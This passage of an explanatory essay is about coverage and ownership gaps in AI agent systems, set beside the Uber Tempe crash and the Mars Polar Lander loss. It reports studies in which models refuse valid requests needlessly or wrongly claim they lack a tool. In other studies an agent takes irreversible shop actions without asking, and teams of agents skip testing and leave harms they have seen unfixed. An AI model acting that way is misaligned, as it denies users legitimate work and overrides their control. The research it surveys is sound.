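| BERT | extra class, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT | threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT | separate first stage | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| RoBERTa | extra class, 250 training examples | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | permission to answer "out of scope" | 89.2% | 85.6% |

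No system in the 2019 study caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope requests. Thresholds were also unreliable. Rasa, a commercial-style platform, caught 31% with the full training data but only 1% when Larson and colleagues halved the number of examples per category.

Claude caught far more of the out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it made more mistakes on valid ones. The scores Rodrigues and Vas report imply that RoBERTa wrongly refused about 11 of the 4,500 valid test requests and Claude about 158. Given the 10,000 requests above, RoBERTa would misroute about 210 of the 500 out-of-scope requests and refuse about 23 valid ones. Claude would misroute 72 and refuse about 330. Claude also put about twice as many valid requests in the wrong category. Larson and colleagues consider a needless refusal the lesser problem because the user can try again. That is reasonable for a digital assistant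 but less so for a hospital at night.

Rodrigues and Vas also tested a model on requests that were all out of scope. They divided the 150 categories between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first app's 75. It scored 96.8% on the first app's requests and 0% on the second's, because it could only answer with the first app's categories. Claude, given each app's own list of categories, scored about 94% on both.

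General models may be worse at noticing that a case fits no category when the list of categories is longer. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), every language model tested detected out-of-scope requests better when the researchers gave it fewer categories. Adding services leaves fewer gaps, but the coordinating model might miss more of those that remain.

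### Tools that almost fit

An AI agent faces the same problem when none of its tools can do the job. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, includes such cases. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, correctly used no tool in 80.2% of them on average. Open-source models did so in 62.5%.

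Whether a model calls a tool that can't help depends heavily on how the tool fails to fit the request. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave five small models requests, each paired with a single useless tool. The models called randomly chosen tools less than 0.2% of the time. The researchers then chose tools that did the wrong job but took the right kinds of input. In one example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks Nintendo games by title and region. The models called such tools in 11% to 42% of cases, and the rate reached 90% when there were more matching inputs.

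Liu and colleagues then changed one of the tool's inputs so that the request no longer supplied all of them. The tool was as useless as before, but calls to it fell by 58% in one model and 83% in another. The models were partly checking whether the request supplied the tool's inputs, rather than only whether the tool could do the job. Such tests usually pair requests with tools at random, which hides this weakness because a random tool's inputs rarely match the request.

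Training a model to refuse can also make it worse at tasks it could already do. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on public examples of tool use, some of which contained stock refusals. Its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. On one set of 400 simple requests, it failed to call the tool 374 times, and in 255 of those answers it wrote that it had no access to the tool it had just been given.

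Removing the stock refusals restored most of the accuracy, but the model then declined only 180 of 240 requests that no tool could serve, down from 213 before any of this training. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool that calculates the internal rate. Kovalenko and Redchych added examples in which the right tool was missing and the model should decline, but these didn't teach it to recognise unsuitable tools, and it still declined only 180 requests. They then added examples with a tool on the right topic that couldn't do the job, and the number rose to 215. However, in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, this version took 64 irreversible actions without asking the user, compared with 24 before.

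Some designers explicitly allow the router not to pick an agent. *AgentGate* (2026) lets it answer directly or escalate the request when no agent should take it. These options help only if the model recognizes when to use them. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed a tool that each task depended on, such as the one that makes a payment, but left related tools in place. Nine language models, working alone and in groups, had trouble detecting that the tasks had become impossible.

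More recent models still have this problem. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, each built an agent to route support tickets according to a company's documents. The researchers deleted the rule for one kind of ticket, and the documents listed the owner of those tickets as undecided. The agents should have left the ticket unassigned or handed it to a person. In 57 of 70 attempts, they sent it to the same plausible team. The models had written this guess into their agents' instructions in advance, where it looked like any other rule. Eight attempts passed, but only because the agents postponed the decision until they had more information, without recognising the gap. The test covered one missing rule in one simulated company, so the failure rate may not apply elsewhere.

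### The Tempe crash

A coverage gap contributed to the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour at night, with an operator in the driver's seat. The pedestrian was pushing her bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs what the software did.

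The system sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other", and used the class to determine each object's likely goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. An object in the "other" class had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crossing had no set goal either. The system could have predicted from the woman's movement that she would cross if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough, but it never did. Whenever an object's class changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

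| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

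The woman was walking across the road the whole time. The sensors detected her early enough, and the system reported no faults. But each time the system reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. When it kept one classification long enough to estimate her path, it predicted she would move in the direction of traffic.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual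 slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber's software already had an "other" class for objects that fit none of its categories, but it assumed that anything in that class would stay where it was. That is a dangerous assumption about an unidentified object in a road. A rejection class is useful only if the system responds sensibly to what it rejects, such as by slowing down.

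The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Phone records showed she was streaming a television programme, and she had looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one in late 2017 and rarely checked the videos of operators at work. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

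Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

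After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing anywhere among a pedestrian's possible goals, keep an object's history when its class changed, and brake without the earlier delay. It also left Volvo's system on. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber could fill the gap once it knew which case to add, and the changes to tracking and braking should also help with cases that nobody has listed.

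### Why tests miss these gaps

Developers usually test a component on the cases they assigned to it, so a gap can go unnoticed even when the component scores perfectly, as with the pneumothorax reader. If they test each dosing program on patients from its own age group, no test includes an eight-year-old. Similarly, Kovalenko and Redchych's refusing model looked perfect on their own tests, and only an outside benchmark exposed the problem.

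Random samples of real requests help find common gaps but often miss rare ones. If one request in 10,000 falls into a gap, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Records of past decisions may also fail to reveal a gap. If the router sends an adult to the adolescent program with a weight of 99.9%, a search of the log for low-confidence decisions will miss the error.

Testers can write out-of-scope cases, but they need to know the boundaries of every component, as the people who checked CLINC150 did. The most useful cases are close to something the system covers. A router for adult dosing questions might reject a request for a train ticket but still accept a dosing question about an eight-year-old.

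Long experience on the road does not guarantee that a missing category will be found either. Uber's vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. Uber trained its operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Comparing those exercises with the software's list of pedestrian goals would have revealed that the list lacked this case.

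## Who does the work that is no component's job?

Uber could fix its software by adding a missing case to a list of pedestrian goals. An ownership gap, where a necessary task is assigned to no one, is harder to spot because every task on the list can have a component that does it well. Spacecraft engineers faced this problem long before there were teams of AI agents.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

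NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the Mars Polar Lander project, and Lockheed Martin was the main contractor. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting as planned just before it entered the atmosphere, but it never made contact again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the software had probably switched off the descent engines while the lander was 40 metres above the ground.

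Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that was supposed to detect the surface. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It then had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. JPL reconstructed the likely sequence:

1. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs opened. This usually made the sensors give a brief false signal, often long enough for two readings.
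2. The software stored the signal as a touchdown but was not yet allowed to act on it.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. It found none, because the false signal had ended long before. The stored touchdown was still in memory, so the software stopped the engines.
4. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the intended 2.4.

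One more line of code that cleared the stored value at every reading would have prevented this. Engineers added it for the lander planned for 2001.

Engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs opened. The software was required to ignore premature signals, but the requirement didn't mention the ones from the legs, and the software designers didn't allow for them. Somebody had assigned the duty, but the people who had it lacked a fact that others on the project knew, so this isn't purely an ownership gap.

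A test of the whole landing system could have exposed the error. Lockheed Martin ran a full-scale test of the landing gear before launch, but a design problem had left the sensors wrongly wired, so they produced no signals. Spaceflight Now quoted Thomas Young, who led a separate review, as saying that engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. When engineers later tested the similar 2001 lander, the sensors gave false signals in four of five trials.

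JPL also found that nobody had formally made a fault tree for the whole system before launch. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as a crash, and works back to everything that could cause it. The project had mostly worked forward from the possible failures of individual parts. Money was short, many key areas had only one engineer, and much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week. Communication between groups broke down, and people had little time to consider how a decision in one area might affect another.

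The lander sent no data during its descent, so other causes remain possible. But JPL's reviewers had little doubt about this one.

### Dividing the work and forgetting to rejoin it

Heath and Staudenmayer (2000) argue in *Coordination neglect* that people make this kind of mistake because of how they think about organising. An organisation has to divide a task and then integrate the results, but people pay more attention to the division. They also tend to improve single components, often by making them highly specialised, even when the components depend closely on each other. When they do try to integrate the work, they communicate too little. Someone who knows a fact finds it hard to imagine not knowing it, and specialists have particular trouble explaining things to specialists in other fields.

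The touchdown requirement looks like an example. A programmer who hasn't watched the legs open on a test stand would find "Ignore premature signals" vague, though it is clear to an engineer who has.

This can happen even when everyone is diligent and careful. Foss (2010), in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, complains that many economics textbooks name coordination and motivation as the two basic problems of organisation and then devote about 95% of their space to motivation. AI developers have a similar bias when they train and test each model to be honest and refuse harmful requests. That training mostly concerns what a single agent tends to do, and doesn't determine which of nine agents will check the finished product.

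### Tracing a failure to a component

When a divided system fails, it can be hard to find which component to repair. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that used several components to write captions for images. They point out that an error can grow or disappear as it passes from one component to the next, so you can't tell from a bad caption where the error began.

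Repairing one component may not help the whole system. Suppose one component lists the objects in a photograph, with a confidence for each, and a second writes a caption about them. The confidences are always 20 percentage points too high, so the developers have set the second component to ignore any object below 70%. A cat that should get 60% gets 80% and appears in the caption. If somebody corrects the confidences, the cat drops to 60% and disappears from the caption. The first component is now more accurate, but the captions are worse until somebody lowers the cut-off to 50%. A repair can also make no difference. If the second component never mentions more than two objects, it doesn't matter whether the first finds a third.

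Nushi and colleagues judged repairs to components by their effect on the whole system. They had people simulate a better version of a component and estimated how much the final result would improve, so designers could find out which repair was worthwhile before building it.

That system predates today's language models, but some recent methods rest on a similar idea. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several methods for finding which agent and which step caused a group of language-model agents to fail. For one of them, AgenTracer, researchers trained a model on records of runs in which they had planted faults, or which they had replayed with a step changed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that several causes can interact in one failure. Even a good method may therefore not find a single agent or step responsible.

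Other researchers sort failures by kind. The best-known scheme comes from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group concerns the system's design, including the instructions each agent receives. The second is misalignment between agents, for example when one ignores what another has told it. The third concerns checks on the result, where an ownership gap is most likely to show. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the scheme to agents that investigate technical faults and found that failures of checking strongly predicted task failure.

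Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models would not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison of agent systems to organisations, which can fail badly because of their structure even when every member is capable.

Finding which agent made a mistake, and at which step, is of limited use when the problem is a necessary task that no agent did. The record of a run has no entry for a test that no agent performed. Researchers can still apply Nushi and colleagues' logic by assigning the missing task to an agent and running the whole system again.

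### Eight programmers and a manager

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of Claude agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. Every agent in a team was a copy of the same model, so the teams did not lack general ability. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found that teams behaved less safely than single agents, so the gaps they report are probably larger than those on an average task.

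In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from. Treating a patient cost \$4,000 and discharging one cost \$500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to \$1,000 or less.

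No program could do both on the test set, which had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. If the program treats $n$ patients, the average cost in dollars is

$$\frac{4000n + 500(100-n)}{100} = 500 + 35n.$$

The budget therefore allows at most 14 treatments, so a program that stays within it must miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Catching 95% of them requires treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of \$1,445 or more. The agents knew both targets and had to choose a compromise.

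Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent working alone with a team of a manager and eight programmers. The manager split the work into eight modules and assigned one to each programmer. The programmers shared a workspace but couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that attracts many readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing Mythos Preview only on the news task would therefore not have revealed its large gap on sepsis.

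The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of why people in a crowd may fail to help in an emergency. (Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* lists "diffusion of responsibility and authority" among the factors common to several spacecraft losses.) To measure it, they had another model read the agents' transcripts and answer three main questions: whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether any agent saw that the program was harming patients, and, if so, whether an agent tried to fix the problem. The model had to support every "yes" with an exact quotation. It also recorded whether agents passed the problem to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing.

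Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover harm, and to try to fix the harm they discovered. This is partly a side effect of developers training agents to stay within their instructions. Staying within instructions is a good habit, because an agent that rewrites other people's work uninvited can be dangerous too.

The researchers then tried several changes to the team. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the plain team's safety score, averaged over the five models. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. The middle column shows the sepsis gain that remains after statistically adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted repair.

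| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain | Sepsis: gain after adjustment | News: gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

On sepsis, the three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. That fits the theory well but doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. On news, they account for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Agents in plain teams noticed harm in about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs. Something else must explain most of the gap on news, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't identify it.

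The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any programmer's files. Teams with a lead tested and repaired their programs much as single agents did. But a lead on its own was less dependable than the average for sepsis suggests. It added 79 points for Mythos Preview and nothing for Opus 4.1, and the average gain on news was too small to distinguish from zero.

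The safety document worked differently. The manager wrote down what the finished system had to achieve and gave this to every programmer before dividing the work. The document hardly changed how often anyone tested the program, and the researchers infer that it made each programmer more cautious within its own module. That would explain why the lead and the document worked best together. On sepsis, only the combination reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. It was also the most reliable change on news, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

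Group chat let the agents raise problems, but no agent was responsible for doing so. It added 54 points on sepsis with Mythos Preview and subtracted 3 with Opus 4.6. Review was also unreliable, whether the programmers reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everyone, or each programmer had a separate reviewer. It was unreliable even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer could send back the module it was reviewing, but the harm came from all eight modules together.

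In another version, every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the whole system and should fix any safety problem, wherever it came from. This didn't close the sepsis gap either. Each programmer had the same duty as the safety lead and much the same permission to act. The main difference was that seven others shared that duty and permission, which should matter if responsibility diffuses.

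In a third set of tests, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ordinary clients and some for clients who wanted, for example, to get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' score above the single agent's. For most other models, the gap between teams and a single agent was smaller to begin with.

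All of these models come from one developer, and the researchers treat the single agent's compromise as the right one. That seems fair for sepsis, where the alternative is to miss many more patients. But the safety lead moved the team towards catching more cases at a higher cost, rather than making it better at both goals.

### When every agent works for somebody else

Unlike the sepsis programmers, who had the same client, the agents studied in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each work for a different user but share something limited, such as a calendar. Each agent can serve its own user sensibly while no agent looks after the overall result. *Worse Together* compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, except that the comparison in the last row held across the models tested.

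| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | a lead told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | telling the agents the order of priority (about 97%) |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled | 70.5% | firmer instructions about booking (95.3%) |
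| A group order or booking | honoured one user's special request about twice as often | | making agents read their messages before paying |

The computing budget comes closest to a pure ownership gap. In one scenario, four researchers wanted jobs that needed 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of the GPT models. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

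In the clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones, and then rebook the patients they had moved. When facts about a patient arrived in several calls, some agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 failed to get the patient a same-day appointment, so the trouble was mostly not missing information. Often the agent had booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient. Telling every agent not to settle for an alternative, to act on facts from other callers and to book before ending the call solved most of the problem without a lead.

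Having a lead barely helped with group orders. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders in which Opus 5 had failed to honour a request, such as a user's wish to order only a side dish. A plain rerun succeeded 45.5% of the time, and letting only a lead pay raised this to 47.4%. The agent that paid had usually been sent the request, but often the message hadn't yet reached its working context. When the software blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages, the success rate rose to 73.1%.

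Even agents with the same goal and the same information may need somebody to assign the work. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each chose between two services without seeing the others' choices. From the paper's numbers, it appears that service A could complete six jobs and service B two. After a shared report that A was working, each agent's sensible choice was A. But if all nine choose A, they complete six jobs and B goes unused. If each agent chooses at random, with an 81% probability of picking A, they complete 7.29 jobs on average. A coordinator could get all eight done by sending two agents to B and the other seven to A.

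### What an owner can and cannot fix

An owner helps most when somebody can state the duty in a sentence and the owner can test the finished system. The sepsis lead could run the program on patient records, see which patients it missed and change the code. In the imaginary hospital, an ordinary program could own part of the duty to follow up. Every night it could check each scan report that recommends a visit against the list of bookings, and alert a member of staff if the visit hasn't been booked. Judging by HSIB's findings, even an owner this simple would be an improvement in many hospitals.

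However, an owner can't reconcile goals that conflict. No safety lead could have caught 95% of the sepsis cases for \$1,000 per patient, and the choice between lives and money belongs to whoever set the two targets. Authority also can't make up for information that hasn't arrived, as the group orders show.

An owner may also have to rely on other people's accounts of their work, so handoff loss can affect the people who check a system as much as the components inside it. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assigned more than 50 senior experts to find anything that could go wrong with Mars Polar Lander's arrival. They made the fault tree that the project had lacked, and it included a false touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin then described how it had designed and tested the software, which left the experts with no concerns. The duty had an owner by then, and the experts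 had asked the right question, but they needed to see the code itself or a landing-gear test with the sensors correctly wired.

The hospital's nightly program would have a similar weakness. It could detect that a patient with a shadow on the lung had no appointment, but not that an appointment was at the wrong clinic or three months too late. It would also miss a report that described something serious but left out the recommendation for a visit. To catch these mistakes, an owner would have to understand scans, treatment and scheduling well enough to notice when they don't fit together, which is a much broader job than any of the three the hospital originally assigned.

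## When does a chain of agents beat a single agent?

An owner who has to understand the scans, the treatment and the schedule is already close to doing the whole job, so it may be simpler to give all the work to one agent. That agent would lose no information in handoffs, but its record would grow longer with every step.

Findings on this question appear to conflict. Two papers from spring 2026 prove that a single agent with the same information and budget can always do at least as well as agents that pass messages. A few months earlier, a group of researchers completed a task of more than a million steps without an error by giving each step to a separate agent.

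### Why a note can't add information

Suppose one agent reads a patient's full record and writes a note, and another agent chooses a treatment from the note alone. The *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, implies that the note can't contain more information about the right treatment than the record does. It may contain less if the first agent leaves out relevant facts.

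Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this to language models. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the message that another agent would get instead. Because $M$ depends on $Y$ only through $C$,

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The rest of the proof is short. An agent with the full record could write the same note, put the record aside and decide exactly as the other agent would, which would give it the same error rate. It is also free to do something better, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher.

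Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general version in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. If messages in a network of agents never loop back, the network can't beat a central decision maker who sees everything that enters the network and makes the best possible use of it. This holds even when the agents use tools.

Ao and colleagues also show how to measure what a message loses. Suppose that among patients with a shadow on the lung, half have records that imply a 90% chance of cancer and half have records that imply 10%. An agent that reads the record and picks the likelier diagnosis is wrong 10% of the time. If the agent instead receives a note that mentions only the shadow, the chance of cancer is 50% for every patient, and the agent is wrong half the time. In their theorem, the loss depends on how far the note moves these probabilities from those the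 record supports. A note that read only "high risk" or "low risk" would lose nothing by this measure, although it leaves out almost the whole record.

In practice, a chain can be much less accurate than a single agent. Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. A single agent answered 90.7% correctly, while relays of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%. Guessing would have scored 25%. But a three-agent relay that passed on a probability for each answer scored 75.2%, so much of the loss came from the form of the message.

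The theorem does not rule out gains from agents that bring in new information. On questions about an invented body of facts, the same model scored 24.3% without a tool for looking them up and 82.7% with one. Ao and colleagues also tested reviewers on eight small scheduling problems. An agent that planned from short reports got five right, as did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer that could open the original records got all eight. The plans were already the best possible from the reports, so more thought would not have helped. The experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander's software from Lockheed Martin's description were in much the same position as the reviewer with only the reports.

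Tran and Kiela tested their claim on questions that require several linked facts, such as finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models, and gave each arrangement the same number of reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, in which two agents debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent's lead nearly disappeared, at 42.6% against 42.3% for the best team. Teams did better with 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement.

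The chain and the single agent also made different mistakes. On one set of questions, a chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but more often the chain drifted away from the question. In 72 cases only the chain was right, and in 124 only the single agent was.

The theorem concerns the best possible use of a record, but a real model can fail to use a fact in front of it. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the words in the questions' context with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, a chain of agents did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the chain ahead, so a longer context alone wasn't enough in this test. *PACE* (2026) points out that the single agent's advantage depends on a fixed total budget for reasoning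 and on the agent not reasoning worse as its context grows.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle on which long contexts greatly harm performance. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In the tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading reasoning models could handle five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

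Even a very good model would fail eventually. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 moves without an error and practically no chance of completing a million.

Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a new agent that sees only what it needs for that move. Several agents attempt the same move independently, and the system accepts an answer once it is $v$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

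$$\frac{p^v}{p^v + (1-p)^v}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a lead of three votes, a wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers, because an agent that gets the format wrong has often made another mistake.

Voting works best on small pieces of a problem. An agent that is right on 99% of moves but answers 1,000 at a time gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never include enough correct answers to win. When the work was split into single moves, fairly small models without special training in reasoning were accurate enough to solve the 20-disk puzzle.

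Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, so the experiment tested how reliably agents can carry out steps. They acknowledge that a person or a model could instead write a program that solves the puzzle. MAKER therefore doesn't show the best way to solve the Towers of Hanoi, but it is good evidence that splitting a task can prevent errors from building up.

### Weighing long contexts against handoffs

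Anchan and Sen put both effects into one model. A task is a chain of $L$ steps and succeeds only if every step does. A step fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$, where $c$ is the number of tokens in the agent's context. They convert each probability into a loss, $g(c) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon(c))$, so that they can add losses across steps instead of multiplying probabilities of success. A 1% chance of failure is a loss of about 0.01, and a total loss of $G$ means the whole task succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$.

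Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose the numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Ledger example |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | steps in the task | varies |
| $c_0$ | tokens in the task statement | 1,000 |
| $k$ | tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| $s$ | tokens in a handoff note | 300 |
| $g_0$ | loss per step before any effect of context | 0.002 |
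| $\lambda$ | extra loss per token of context | 0.000005 |
| $h$ | loss from each handoff | 0.02 |
| $m$ | steps per agent | to be chosen |

At step $t$, a single agent has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in its context. Now suppose that a new agent takes over after every step. Each agent after the first sees the task statement, a note and its own step, which makes $c_0 + s + k$ tokens however long the task has been running. Splitting avoids the difference between the two losses at each step from the second onwards, and it costs $L-1$ handoffs. Its total advantage is

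$$D(L) = \sum_{t=2}^{L}\bigl[g(c_0+kt) - g(c_0+s+k)\bigr] - (L-1)h.$$

The simplest case is a loss that rises in a straight line, $g(c) = g_0 + \lambda c$. Each term in the sum is then $\lambda\bigl(k(t-1) - s\bigr)$, and adding them up gives

$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right).$$

Splitting wins when the second bracket is positive, that is, when $L$ is greater than $2(h+\lambda s)/(\lambda k)$. The shortest task for which it wins therefore has

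$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

steps, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. (If the formula gives less than 2, $L^*$ is 2, because a single step involves no handoff.)

In the ledger example, $\lambda k$ is 0.002 and $\lambda s$ is 0.0015. The fraction is $2 \times 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5$, so $L^* = 22$. From the twelfth transaction onwards, each handoff avoids more loss than it causes. Splitting doesn't reduce the total loss until the twenty-second, because the later handoffs must first offset the early ones, which cause more loss than they avoid.

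Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent handles $m$ steps of a long task, the part of the average loss per step that depends on $m$ is

$$\frac{\lambda k m}{2} + \frac{h}{m}.$$

The first term grows because each agent builds up more context before it stops, and the second shrinks because there are fewer handoffs. The sum is smallest when

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}},$$

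which is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ for the ledger. Four and five transactions per agent are equally good on a long ledger. The next table applies the model to ledgers of several lengths.

| Transactions | Single agent succeeds | One transaction per agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

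When each agent handles five transactions, a chain beats a single agent from the eighth transaction on, much earlier than the formula for $L^*$ suggests. The 22-step crossover applies only when each agent takes one step, so a designer who tested only that version would keep a single agent for too long.

If $\lambda$ is zero, the agent is as reliable with a long context as with a short one. Splitting the work then gains nothing and each handoff loses some reliability, so the single agent is at least as good at any length. This is the case in which Tran and Kiela's and Ao and colleagues' theorems apply to a real agent, which is why they don't conflict with MAKER. If reliability instead falls for a while and then levels off, single-step agents may never catch up with a single agent even though agents with longer turns do, because the gain over several steps can make up for the loss from one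 handoff.

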